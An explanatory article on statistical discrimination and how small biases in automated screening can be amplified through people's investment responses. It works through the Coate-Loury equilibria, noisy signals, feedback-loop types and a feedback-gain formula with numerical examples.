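# How small biases in deployed AI systems can be amplified by feedback equilibria

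## Background: screening people with imperfect information

Employers, lenders, colleges and public agencies often have to judge people on qualities they cannot observe, such as whether an applicant would do a job well or repay a loan. Many now use statistical models for this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the usual design. A developer trains a model on past cases with known outcomes, the model uses a new person's recorded characteristics to make a prediction, and a decision rule, typically a cut-off, turns the prediction into a yes or a no. The prediction is uncertain, and the records behind it contain errors and gaps and also reflect earlier decisions.

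When group membership correlates with a hidden quality, it improves guesses about that quality, so a decision-maker who cares only about profit has a reason to use it. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines it as using observable characteristics as a proxy for unobservable ones that matter to the outcome, and stresses that it requires no hostility towards anyone.

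Suppose a firm screens applicants for technical jobs with such a model, and the model slightly underestimates one group's chance of being competent, perhaps because the firm had little data on that group. Applicants from the group now need somewhat better test results than others to get the job. The next cohort hears about this from older friends and must decide whether a year of training is worth the money. If fewer of them train, the group will be less competent in the firm's next batch of data, and retraining the model on that data will appear to confirm its low estimate. If they train as much as before, the new data may correct the error, as long as the firm hires enough of them to see how competent they are.

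In the economic models, a person is qualified if she has the skill, or the ability to repay, that the screener is looking for. A group's qualification rate is the share of its members who are qualified. Investment is a step, such as the year of training, that takes money, time or effort and makes a person qualified before the assessment. The screener, which may be a manager or a program, sees only a signal, such as a test score, a CV or a credit history. It accepts everyone whose signal reaches a certain level, called the standard, and it may set different standards for different groups.

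Any standard lets through some people who are not qualified and turns away some who are. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the screener accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. Training raises a person's chance of acceptance from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so the return to investing in training is the reward for acceptance multiplied by the difference between the two rates. A screener that accepts everybody or rejects everybody gives nobody a reason to train. An equilibrium is a state in which the screener's rule is the best response to how people invest and their investment is the best response to the rule. Such a state can be both unfair and wasteful.

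### Taste, signals and beliefs

The oldest economic account of unequal treatment is based on prejudice rather than information. Gary Becker proposed in 1957 that some employers dislike employing Black workers and will give up profit to avoid it. His theory assumes that Black and white workers are equally productive. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, reports the main objection, pressed by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that unprejudiced employers should earn more and, over time, take over the market. Later models address this objection by assuming that job search is slow. If some firms will not hire Black workers, those workers have worse prospects elsewhere and accept lower offers, so even unprejudiced firms can profit by offering them less. A machine-learning model trained to predict performance has no prejudice of its own, but it can reproduce the prejudice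 of the managers whose ratings it was trained on.

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) offers an explanation of discrimination that doesn't require employers to be prejudiced. It argues that an employer who finds it expensive to learn about individuals will use race or sex as a stand-in for the missing information. Phelps compared this employer to a traveller in a strange town who expects the hotel restaurant to be worse than the average place outside, and so eats out without investigating and sometimes misses a better dinner. The employer's prior belief may come from experience, or from a general view that prejudice in society holds some people back as they grow up. In the second case, Phelps noted in a parenthesis, the discrimination perpetuates itself.

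The formula behind this is short. In the notation of Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, the best estimate of a person's skill is a weighted average of her own score and her group's average:

expected skill = γ × score + (1 − γ) × group average

The weight γ is the reliability of the test, which equals the variance of true skill divided by the variance of true skill plus the variance of the test's error. It lies between 0 and 1. With a perfect test γ is 1 and the group drops out. With a worthless one γ is 0 and everybody gets the group average. (Skill is a quantity on a scale in this model, so the group average does the job that the qualification rate does when people are simply qualified or not.)

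Suppose two applicants both score 70 on a test with reliability 0.6, but one comes from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. The first applicant's expected skill is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66, and the second's is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. A firm that requires an expected skill of at least 64 hires the first and rejects the second. Members of the first group therefore need a score of about 66.7 to be hired, and members of the second need about 73.3.

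The groups may instead have the same average skill, but the test may measure one group less accurately. Phelps treated this only as a "further case", and spent more time on the possibility that ability varies more widely among Black applicants, which would make their scores more credible than those of white applicants. Aigner and Cain found that assumption unappealing. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students, and centred their analysis on the noisier signal. If both groups average 60 and the test's reliability is 0.6 for one and 0.3 for the other, a score of 70 implies expected skills of 66 and 63, and a score of 50 implies 54 and 57. The noisier test moves estimates closer to the group average, which hurts strong candidates and helps weak ones. If employers pay each worker a wage equal to her expected skill, these effects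 cancel and both groups earn the same on average, so Aigner and Cain denied that this version of the model shows economic discrimination.

Screening works differently when the decision is yes or no, because an overestimate doesn't help a candidate whose estimate is still below the bar. Aigner and Cain give an extreme example in which the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for Black workers, ability is the same in both groups, and firms hire only people whose expected skill exceeds the average. Half of the white workers get jobs and none of the Black workers do. Competition for few places has a similar effect. In a model by Cornell and Welch that Fang and Moro describe, one group can send employers more signals than the other, and as the number of candidates per place rises, the probability that this group fills every place approaches one. Which group is favored depends on how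 selective the screener is. If the bar were below the average the groups share, the group with the noisier signal would pass more easily.

The discussion so far has treated applicants' skills as fixed. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) gives a hiring example that shows why this assumption matters. Half the men and half the women are qualified. Each takes a test with a high or low result, and four in five men with a high result are qualified, compared with three in five women. The employer gains 1 from hiring a qualified applicant and loses 2 from hiring an unqualified one, so it hires only applicants whose chance of being qualified is at least two thirds. It therefore hires every man with a high result and nobody else. The true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% for men, and both are zero for women. Patty and Penn hold qualifications fixed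 in this example. If applicants could choose whether to become qualified, training would raise a man's chance of being hired by 60 percentage points but would not change a woman's, so the next cohort of women would probably train at a lower rate than the men.

Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz added this response to Phelps's model in 1983. In their version, as Fang and Moro present it, workers choose how much to invest in their skills, and employers pay them a wage equal to their expected skill. The best level of investment is proportional to the reliability of the signal, so a group whose scores are half as reliable invests half as much. The groups still differ at the start in how accurately the test measures them. In Arrow's 1973 model, even groups that start out identical can end up with different skills solely because employers hold different beliefs about them, and those beliefs are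 then correct.

### What counts as a bias

Different situations could lead a firm to set the same pair of standards, 66.7 points for one group and 73.3 for a second. The second group's average might really be 50. It might be 60, and the firm might wrongly believe it is 50. Or the firm might correctly put the average at 60 but use a test with a reliability of 0.3 for that group.

Only the last two involve the kind of bias that matters for feedback, which is either an error in the estimate of a group's qualification rate or a signal that is less informative about one group than another. This differs from a gap in outcomes, because an accurate model will accept groups at different rates if their qualification rates differ, and a biased model can accept them at equal rates if it underrates the better-qualified group by the right amount. A flaw in a test also need not be a bias of this kind. Aigner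 and Cain point out that if one group scores lower than another by a constant amount at every level of skill, an employer who knows this can add the difference back without losing any information. The flaw becomes a problem when the employer does not know about it or uses a model that cannot correct for it.

Aigner and Cain doubted that employers' mistakes could explain much discrimination. An employer who persistently underrated a group would overpay for everyone else and lose business to better-informed rivals. They noted that this holds only if rivals do not all make the same mistake, an assumption that seems less safe when many firms buy their screening from the same supplier. The argument also requires employers to learn how good people really are, but an employer learns this only about those it hires. Theorists have since become more willing to study wrong beliefs. Onuchic's survey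 covers a model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg in which each evaluator learns partly from the reports of earlier evaluators, who may themselves have been biased.

An error can also disappear without anyone correcting the estimate. If members of an underrated group stop training, their qualification rate may fall until it matches the estimate. The group is still harmed, even though the estimate is no longer biased by the definition above. Phelps ended with a related warning that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

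### Where a decision re-enters the system

In the mid-2010s, the UK immigration system used an algorithm that rated visa applications green, amber or red. *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop* (Actuaries Digital, 2023), drawing on a book by Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson, reports that the developers built the algorithm on records of past visa breaches, but later updates also counted negative immigration decisions as breaches. Officers were more likely to refuse applicants whom the algorithm had flagged, for instance because of their nationality. Each refusal then went into the data as further evidence against similar applicants, so their ratings could get worse without any change in applicants' behaviour.

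That is one of several routes. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguished five types of feedback loop by the part of the process that a decision alters, and checked the scheme against 27 papers on the subject.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or stays | A college admits few members of a group, and fewer of them apply the next year |
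| Individual | The person's actual qualities | Students study harder to meet a published admission rule |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics, without the qualities behind them | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes a supposedly risky borrower more likely to default |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A firm learns about the skills only of the people it hired |

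The visa case best fits the outcome loop, though in a crude form, because the refusal itself was recorded as the result. The loops are sometimes hard to tell apart. A student who prepares for an admission test may learn something useful (individual loop) or only learn how to pass the test (feature loop), and Pagan and colleagues criticize many papers for blurring the two. They call both reactions "adversarial", meaning strategic, and include honest study as well as gaming. Investment in the economists' sense is therefore an adversarial individual loop in their terms.

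Feedback can widen a gap between groups, but it can also correct an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends an item to 1,000 users from two groups of almost equal size. In one run, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current share. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 members to 89 within 10,000 steps. In another run, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error faded. The second result depends on the assumption that the platform keeps receiving accurate information about the people it underrates, but a firm that rejects those people receives none.

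The individual loop and the model loop therefore matter most when screening applicants. A wrong estimate can become true because people respond to it (the individual loop), or stay wrong because the people who would disprove it never get the chance (the model loop). Real systems may contain both loops. Austria's public employment service scored job-seekers on their prospects. Baumann reports that it gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. If that support would have helped them find work, the low scores contributed to the outcome they predicted.

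### Fixed and changeable traits

Research on algorithmic fairness has mostly left out the individual loop, in which people respond to the rule used to sort them. As Patty and Penn put it, this research usually starts with people whose traits are given and looks for a rule that sorts them accurately and fairly. In economic models that follow Arrow, people decide whether to acquire the trait, taking the rule into account.

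Whether qualifications are fixed or people can invest in them affects how to read even the field's best-known theorem, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published in 2016. As Patty and Penn state it, no rule can both make errors at the same rates in two groups and have its yeses and noes be equally reliable for both, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal qualification rates. The designer has to take those rates as given if qualifications are fixed, but if people can invest, the rates depend partly on the rule, so tuning it to current rates also affects future ones. Patty and Penn add that the same employer and applicants may have more than one possible equilibrium, and the hiring rule in one can satisfy a fairness criterion that the rule in another violates.

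## Self-fulfilling discrimination: how a belief about a group can make itself true

Employers can give two identical groups different reasons to acquire skills by expecting different things of them. Arrow set out how this could work in *The Theory of Discrimination* (working paper 1971, published 1973). In the model, as Fang and Moro present it, a firm must pay to test whether a worker can do a skilled job, and it pays the skilled wage only to workers who can. If half of a group has the skill, the firm pays for two tests on average to find one skilled worker. If a quarter has it, the firm pays for four. Competition between firms sets the wage at what a skilled worker produces minus the cost of finding her. If she produces 100 and a test costs 10, the wage is 80 in the first group and 60 in the second. Fewer people will train for 60 than for 80, so the second group's lower rate of skill can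 persist even if training costs its members no more than anyone else.

Fang and Moro point out that someone without the skill would earn nothing in the skilled job and something in an unskilled one, so she would never apply for the skilled job, and the firm would have nobody to screen out. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a version without this problem, and most later work starts from it. They also moved the discrimination from pay to job assignment. They argued that paying two groups differently for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect, while giving one group fewer of the good jobs is harder to see.

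### The model step by step

Every worker in Coate and Loury's model has a job, and employers decide who gets the more demanding and better paid one. The reasoning is the same if the choice is between hiring and rejecting. Events happen in this order:

1. Each person learns what training would cost her. Costs differ between people, but the spread of costs is the same in both groups.
2. She decides whether to train. She has not met an employer yet, so she has to go by the standard she expects to face.
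3. Chance pairs her with an employer, who sees her group and her signal but not whether she trained.
4. The employer accepts or rejects her.

The employer gains something from accepting a qualified person and loses something from accepting an unqualified one. To decide, it combines its estimate of the group's qualification rate, π, with the signal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

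odds that she is qualified = π / (1 − π) × (frequency of her signal among qualified people / its frequency among unqualified people)

The employer accepts her if these odds are at least as large as the loss from a bad hire divided by the gain from a good one. Coate and Loury assume that higher signals are relatively more common among qualified people, so the employer's best rule is to accept anyone whose signal meets a set standard. The employer sets a higher standard for a group if it believes a smaller share of that group is qualified.

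A person trains if her cost is no higher than the return to investing. If G(c) stands for the share of people whose training costs c or less, an equilibrium has to satisfy

π = G(reward × [true positive rate − false positive rate])

with both rates taken at the standard that an employer with the estimate π would choose. The estimate determines the standard, the standard determines the two rates, the rates determine how many people train, and that share has to equal the estimate the employer started with.

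The condition is the same for both groups. If only one value of π satisfies it, both groups must end up at that value. If several values do, employers can hold different beliefs about the two groups and be right about both. Coate and Loury call such beliefs "self-confirming". Other economists use that word for beliefs that may be false but persist because acting on them hides the evidence against them. "Self-fulfilling" is therefore clearer for beliefs that become true because of how people respond to them.

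Coate and Loury use a diagram with two curves to show when there are several equilibria. The first curve shows, for each hiring standard, what share of the group an employer would have to believe is qualified to choose that standard. It slopes downwards, since employers who think more of the group is qualified set lower standards. The second shows the share of people who train at each standard, and is hump-shaped. Each crossing is an equilibrium. The hump lies below the first curve at both ends, so if it rises above that curve anywhere, the two must cross at least twice. It is sure to rise above it if the reward for the job is large enough, or if the employer gains enough from a good hire relative to what it loses from a bad one. There is usually a further equilibrium at zero, where employers think nobody in the group is qualified and accept none of them, so nobody has a reason to train.

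### A worked example

Suppose the test has three possible results, as in one of Coate and Loury's examples. Of the qualified people, 40% pass and 60% get an unclear result. Of the unqualified people, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. A bad hire costs the employer three times what a good hire earns it. The reward for getting the job is 0.65, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a return of 0.3 from training would lead 30% of people to train.

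Anyone who passes must be qualified and anyone who fails must be unqualified, so the employer has to decide only about people with unclear results. A bad hire costs three times what a good one earns, so the employer needs the odds that a person is qualified to be at least 3 to 1. An unclear result is three times as common among qualified people as among unqualified ones (60% against 20%), so it triples those odds. The odds before the test must therefore be at least 1 to 1, which means the employer hires people with unclear results if it estimates that at least 50% of their group is qualified, and rejects them otherwise.

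If employers hire people with unclear results, a qualified person is certain to get the job and an unqualified person has a 20% chance. The return to investing is 0.65 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.52, so 52% of the group trains. Because this is above 50%, employers are right to hire the unclear cases.

If employers reject people with unclear results, a qualified person has a 40% chance of being hired and an unqualified person has none. The return to training is 0.65 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.26, so 26% of the group trains. Because this is below 50%, employers are right to reject the unclear cases.

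Both states are equilibria for the same people, the same test and the same employers. The groups differ only in the behavior of people with training costs between 0.26 and 0.52. These people make up 26% of each group, and they train only if they expect the lenient rule. The effect on hiring is much larger than the effect on training. Under the lenient rule, 61.6% of the group gets the job, compared with 10.4% under the strict rule.

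Coate and Loury show that when there are several equilibria, the ones with higher qualification rates are better for everybody. In the example, someone whose training costs 0.1 trains either way and can expect to gain 0.55 under the lenient rule and 0.16 under the strict one. Someone whose training costs 0.4 gains 0.25 under the lenient rule and nothing under the strict one. Even a person who would never train benefits from the lenient rule, because she has a one in five chance of an unclear result. Employers also do better, because they have more qualified people to choose from. If a good hire is worth 1, their profit per applicant is 0.232 at the better equilibrium and 0.104 at the worse one.

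An applicant can't get her group out of the worse equilibrium by training. Fang and Moro explain that her training slightly raises employers' opinion of everyone else in her group, but she gets no reward for that, so she ignores it when deciding. A small misjudgement by employers won't get the group out either. If they estimate that 28% of the group train when 26% do, they still reject the unclear cases, and 26% still train. The equilibrium is stable in this sense, and so is the one at 52%, though it withstands only smaller errors.

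An employer would see in its records that one group really is half as likely to be qualified as the other. It would be wrong only if it concluded that the group was less able or less willing to learn. It would then be treating a difference that its own behaviour helps to cause as a fixed fact about the group. Coate and Loury think this mistake is an important part of how stereotypes work in practice, but their result doesn't depend on it, because employers who understood the whole mechanism would still reject the unclear cases.

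### A lower chance of acceptance does not itself discourage training

It is easy to summarize the model as "people who expect rejection give up", and this is wrong. Training pays to the extent that it changes a person's chance of acceptance. In the example, employers could use any of these rules:

| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Difference | Share who train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
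| Accept everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0% |
| Reject only those who fail | 100% | 20% | 80 points | 52% |
| Accept only those who pass | 40% | 0% | 40 points | 26% |
| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

Raising the hiring standard from the first row to the second increases the training rate from zero to 52%, and raising it again to the third row halves that rate. When applicants at the margin have signals more typical of the unqualified, a slightly higher standard lowers the false positive rate by more than the true positive rate, which strengthens the incentive to train. Once the standard reaches signals more typical of the qualified, raising it further weakens that incentive, so the share of people who train rises and then falls as the standard increases.

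Stricter hiring can also leave the incentive to train unchanged. In *Complementary Bias*, Craig and Fryer (2018) use a test that half of qualified people pass and half of unqualified people fail, while everyone else gets an unclear result. If an employer stops accepting unclear results, the chance of being accepted falls from 100% to 50% for qualified applicants and from 50% to zero for unqualified ones. The gap is still 50 percentage points, so for a given reward people have as much reason to train as before.

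A lenient hiring rule can discourage training as much as a strict one. Suppose the employer in the three-result example accepts everyone with a pass or an unclear result, and also half of the people who fail. An unqualified person now has a 60% chance of being accepted, and training raises that chance by only 40 percentage points, so 26% of people train, the same share as under the strict rule. This mechanism is behind Coate and Loury's doubts about hiring quotas. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether a screener that accepts fewer people from one group will discourage them from training, encourage them or have no effect.

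### Noisier signals

The return to training can also be low because the screener measures a group less accurately. If test results are only weakly related to who is qualified, the true and false positive rates will be close together under any standard. Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, found the same effect when employers pay each worker her expected skill. Fang and Moro give the derivation. A person with natural ability a who buys X units of training has skill a + bX, and the training costs her cX²/2. The employer doesn't see X, only a noisy score, which it weights by γ, the reliability of the test. One more unit of training raises her skill by b but her expected pay by only γb, and it costs her cX. She stops training when the added pay equals the added cost, at X = γb/c.

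When skills are fixed, a noisier test leaves a group's average pay unchanged. When people choose how much to train, average pay falls because the group trains less and becomes less skilled. Lang and Lehmann (2012) add that the most productive members of the group lose the most.

In this model each group has only one equilibrium, and the gap arises because the test differs in accuracy between the groups. Making the test equally accurate for both would close the gap. In Coate and Loury's model, the gap exists even though the test is equally accurate for both groups.

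The result also depends on employers being unable to see the training. If people can show employers a diploma, members of the group with the noisier signal have a reason to get more education, because a diploma gives employers information that the test doesn't. Lang and Lehmann report evidence for this from the United States. Black test-takers went on to get more additional education than white test-takers who had similar scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test and similar schooling when they took it. It is therefore reasonable to predict that noisy measurement lowers investment in effort and undocumented skills, but that prediction is probably wrong for credentials.

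### Wages that can adjust

Coate and Loury assume that pay is fixed. If employers who doubt a group could offer its members lower pay instead of fewer good jobs, the trap might disappear. Coate and Loury thought that letting pay vary would not change their conclusions, but they did not prove it.

Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, let two firms compete by offering wages that depend on a worker's group and signal. Workers do either a simple job, which anyone can do, or a complex job, which only qualified people can do. Competition leads firms to pay each worker what they expect her to produce. In the simplest case, where the output of the two jobs just adds up, several equilibria can still exist, and the one with the highest training rate is still the best for everyone, so the trap does not depend on fixed wages. Letting pay follow expected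 output does preserve some incentive to train under a very lax standard, because a better signal raises a worker's pay even if everyone gets the complex job.

Moro and Norman's larger objection to the earlier models was that the two groups in them don't affect each other. If the group at 26% moved to 52%, nothing would change for the other group. Moro and Norman found this hard to reconcile with history, since it would mean that the people who imposed Jim Crow laws and apartheid gained nothing from them.

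They addressed this by making the two jobs depend on each other, as engineers and assembly workers do in a factory. When more people in one group train, complex work becomes more plentiful and each hour of it is worth less, while simple work becomes scarcer and is worth more. This weakens the other group's incentive to train. The groups can then specialize, even where a single group on its own would have only one possible equilibrium. In one numerical example with groups of equal size, 26.9% of each group trains under equal treatment. The same example has an unequal equilibrium in which 54.8% of one group and 10% of the other train, and everyone in the second group does the simple job. The 10% are people who would train for no reward. Average welfare, which is pay minus training costs, is 0.320 for both groups under equal treatment. Under unequal treatment, it rises to 0.416 for the favoured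 group and falls to 0.309 for the other.

In this version, the disadvantaged group can't escape by coordinating among themselves, because escaping would also require the other group to train less, which would make that group worse off. This result is more pessimistic than Coate and Loury's, except that both groups can gain from specializing when training is so expensive that nobody would train under equal treatment.

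Moro and Norman's model relies on the strong assumption that firms base pay on a judgement made in advance. They note that if firms could pay each worker for what she individually produced, there would be a single equilibrium, with equal treatment. Lang and Lehmann discuss a related objection, that employers seem to learn how productive their workers are quite quickly, so early misjudgements should matter little in the long run.

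Lang and Lehmann reply with a deliberately unrealistic case. Employers can judge every white worker and every educated Black worker perfectly, but know nothing about uneducated Black workers, and education adds nothing to output. White workers don't bother with education, but Black workers may all get it just so employers can judge them. Employers then know everyone's productivity immediately, yet Black workers still bear a cost that white workers avoid. Fast learning about the people in a job therefore doesn't prove that screening is harmless. Lang and Lehmann leave open how large the effect is in a realistic labour market.

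### Competition between employers

Critics of Becker's theory of prejudice objected that unprejudiced employers should drive out prejudiced ones. That objection has less force here, because the employers are not making a mistake. If an employer in the three-result example starts hiring people with unclear results from the group at 26%, its profit of 0.104 per applicant becomes a loss of 0.184, because only about half of those people are qualified and a bad hire loses three times what a good hire earns. The change doesn't lead more people to train either, since people decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together, or the government would have to step in.

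This changes if one employer is large enough for its rule to affect people's decisions. If it offers a share m of all the openings and promises to hire the unclear cases, while all other employers reject them, the return to investing becomes 0.26 + 0.26m. The promise raises the employer's profit if at least 44% of the group trains, which requires m to be about 70% or more. Coate and Loury make a similar point about promotion inside a firm. A single employer that suspected its low opinion of a group was self-fulfilling could find out by trying different standards on its own workers.

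In Coate and Loury's model, all employers hold the same beliefs, which is natural once an equilibrium exists, because they draw on the same pool of workers. Coate and Loury also admit that they do not explain how the market would reach that equilibrium if employers began with different beliefs and workers could seek out the more lenient ones. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. If trained workers can find the lenient employers, those employers will see better applicants than their rivals do, and leniency may be profitable.

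Competition can also work in the other direction. Lang and Lehmann describe a model by Rosén in which no firm is prejudiced and nobody invests in anything. Workers come across one vacancy at a time and know better than the firm how well the job would suit them. Those with poor chances of an offer are less choosy, so they apply for jobs that suit them less well. Firms notice that applicants from the group with better chances tend to fit better, and prefer them, which is why their chances are better. Equal treatment is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If firms begin to favour one group even slightly, every firm benefits from doing the same. Lang and Lehmann object that the model allows only full discrimination or none, so it can't describe a gradual decline. In their variant, where workers with poor prospects also accept lower pay, equal treatment is stable for some parameter values.

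### Pessimistic applicants

In Coate and Loury's account, the problem starts with employers' beliefs. It could as easily start with applicants' beliefs, because applicants decide whether to train before employers decide whom to hire. Suppose employers in the three-result example are ready to hire the unclear cases from both groups, but years of worse treatment have led members of one group to expect rejection, so only 26% of them train. Employers who find this out will start to reject that group's unclear cases, and the next cohort will be right to expect rejection.

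In Craig and Fryer's model, firms also invest, for example in flexible hours or support for newcomers, to make the workplace a good one for a particular group. Workers can't be sure which firms have invested, just as firms can't be sure which workers have trained, and workers don't apply to firms they doubt. Investment by each side makes investing more worthwhile for the other. In a numerical example where workers and firms are in symmetrical positions, there are three equilibria: everybody invests, nobody does, or a third of each side does. The last of these is unstable. If the shares on both sides are equal and fall below a third, both keep falling until nobody invests.

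Craig and Fryer illustrate this with a thought experiment about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If employers had stopped discriminating on the day it became law, but Black workers had no reason to believe this, the workers would still not have invested, and employers would soon have found their old beliefs confirmed. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, applies the same reasoning to policing. People who fear the police because of past treatment may be more likely to run, and officers who began without prejudice may learn to treat them more harshly.

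Giving the screener an unbiased estimate and a fair rule will end the problem only if people hear about the change, believe it, and have time to respond before the screener next updates its estimate. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether real people invest less when they expect unfair treatment.

### Which group loses

Coate and Loury's equations don't determine which group ends up at 52% and which at 26%. Onuchic finds the same gap across the economic theory of discrimination, which explains little about why people sort each other by some traits and ignore others, or why a particular group gets the worse treatment. Most authors refer to history to explain this. The gap weakens the theory as an explanation of racial or sexual inequality, because the same model would fit a world in which the roles were reversed.

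Group size gives a partial answer, though it can work in either direction. In Craig and Fryer's model, a firm pays a fixed cost to make itself suitable for a group, and the benefit grows with the number of people in the group who might apply. Small minorities are therefore at a disadvantage, and if a group is small enough, no firm will pay the cost. In Moro and Norman's model, a small favoured group has trouble keeping the better jobs to itself. So little complex work gets done that firms start trying out members of the other group, who then have a reason to train. In their example, this happens when the favoured group makes up less than about 21% of the workforce. Below that level, the group could keep its position only by law, and it would also gain the most from such a law.

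The equations don't determine which outcome each group reaches, so something outside them must, and it can be much smaller than slavery or apartheid. In the three-result example, suppose an employer initially estimates that 51% of one group and 49% of the other are trained. It will hire applicants with unclear results from the first group and reject them from the second. If people respond to those rules, 52% of the first group and 26% of the second will train, even if the groups were identical and the initial difference was an error.

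## When a small bias grows and when it fades

The 2-point gap between 51% and 49% grew to 26 points because the two estimates lay on either side of 50%. If the employer had estimated 60% for one group and 58% for the other, it would have hired the unclear cases from both, and 52% of each group would have trained. A bias of a given size can vanish, stay the same or grow many times over, depending on how people respond to it and how their response changes the next estimate.

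### The feedback gain

Each round of the loop ends when the screener measures the group's new qualification rate and updates its estimate. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) treats a whole round as one function that takes a qualification rate and returns the next one. An equilibrium is a rate that the function returns unchanged.

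The slope of this function is the feedback gain, m. It is the number of points the next round's true qualification rate moves when the estimate moves by one point. If lowering the estimate from 40% to 39% lowers the next true rate from 40% to 39.5%, the gain is 0.5. We assume for now that m is between 0 and 1 and is the same at every estimate.

Suppose a group is at equilibrium and a coding mistake makes the screener understate its rate by 2 points, once. With a gain m of 0.5, the next cohort's true rate is 1 point below the equilibrium. The screener measures that cohort correctly, so its new estimate is also 1 point below, and the cohort after that falls short by half a point. Each round multiplies the shortfall by m, so the error fades.

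Now suppose the fault stays. The screener measures every cohort but always takes b points off, perhaps because the managers whose ratings it uses mark the group down. The estimate then falls short for two reasons: the new fault, b, and the response to last round's shortfall, which is m times that shortfall. It starts at b, grows to b + mb, then to b + mb + m²b, and settles at the value x for which x = mx + b. The final gap between this group's estimate and that of an identical group without the fault is therefore

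estimated gap = b / (1 − m)

With b at 2 points and m at 0.5, the gap grows from 2 points to 3, then to 3.5, and approaches 4. With m at 0.9, it approaches 20.

| Gain m | One-off error of 2 points: shortfall five rounds later | Permanent error of 2 points: final estimated gap | Part of that gap that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.06 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 4 | 2 |
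| 0.9 | 1.18 | 20 | 18 |

The last column shows how much the group's true qualification rate has fallen. At a gain of 0.9, the true rate has fallen by 18 of the 20 points, so the estimate is still only 2 points too low, as it was at the start.

When the gain m is close to 1, small differences in it greatly change the final gap. The same 2-point fault ends as a gap of 10 points if m is 0.8 and 40 points if m is 0.95. The gap also grows slowly. At a gain of 0.9, it is still below 14 points after ten rounds, which could be ten years if a round is a graduating class. At a gain of exactly 1, the fault would add 2 points every round with no limit, and above 1 even a one-off error would grow. In practice the growth would eventually stop, because the gain changes as the rate moves and the number of people left to discourage is limited.

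The same formula appears in a setting where nobody changes their behaviour. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models whose outputs end up in their own later training data, as happens when people use an image tagger to label the photos they post online. Suppose each round adds h examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and the model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most δ. Taori and Hashimoto prove that its total bias cannot exceed δ × (h + k) / h. This is b / (1 − m) with δ in place of b and the model's share of the new labels in place of m. If δ is 2 points, the limit is 4 points when the model supplies half of the new labels and 20 points when it supplies nine in ten.

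### What the gain consists of

As in the equilibrium condition for Coate and Loury's model, the next qualification rate is G(wβ), with w for the reward and β for the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. By the chain rule, the slope of this function is

m = G′(wβ) × w × β′

G′ measures how many people have training costs near the return they can expect. β′ measures how much the gap between the two acceptance rates widens or narrows when the estimate changes.

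Suppose the reward is 0.65, as in the worked example, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that G′ is 1. Suppose also that the signal is now a continuous score, and that a 1-point drop in the estimate raises the standard enough to bring the two rates 1 point closer. The return to investing then falls by 0.0065, and 0.65% of the group stops training. The gain is 0.65, so the error fades. If twice as many people had costs near the margin, the gain would be 1.3 and the same error would grow.

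How much the hiring standard changes depends largely on how reliable the test is. Under the formula for expected skill, a firm that lowers its estimate of a group's average by one point must require (1 − γ)/γ more points on the test from the group's members, which is 0.67 points if the test's reliability is 0.6 and 2.33 points if it is 0.3. With a very good test, the group's reputation hardly matters, and Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single group. Their theorem applies if a firm gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one, and some rule accepts at least 99% of qualified people and at most 1% of unqualified ones. With the reward and costs of the worked example, it implies that a group in which between 10% and 90% of members are qualified at the start ends with at least 58.5% qualified. A perfect test would bring that share to 65%.

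An equilibrium is stable if m is between −1 and 1, because a small error then shrinks each round. Coate and Loury express the same condition with their two curves: the employers' curve must be steeper than the workers' curve where they cross, ignoring signs. In Liu and colleagues' model, the chain rule requires w × G′ × |β′| to be below 1. Their Proposition 5.1 cites the chain rule but wrongly concludes that an equilibrium is locally stable whenever G′(wβ) is smaller than |β′|. For example, if the reward w is 1, G′ is 2 and β′ is 3, their condition holds, but the gain is 6, so errors grow sixfold in a round.

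A more general version of this condition, from machine learning, covers any model that changes the data it later learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model, with a threshold set by the shape of the model's loss function. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that above the threshold this result is only no longer guaranteed, so a strong response does not prove that errors will keep growing.

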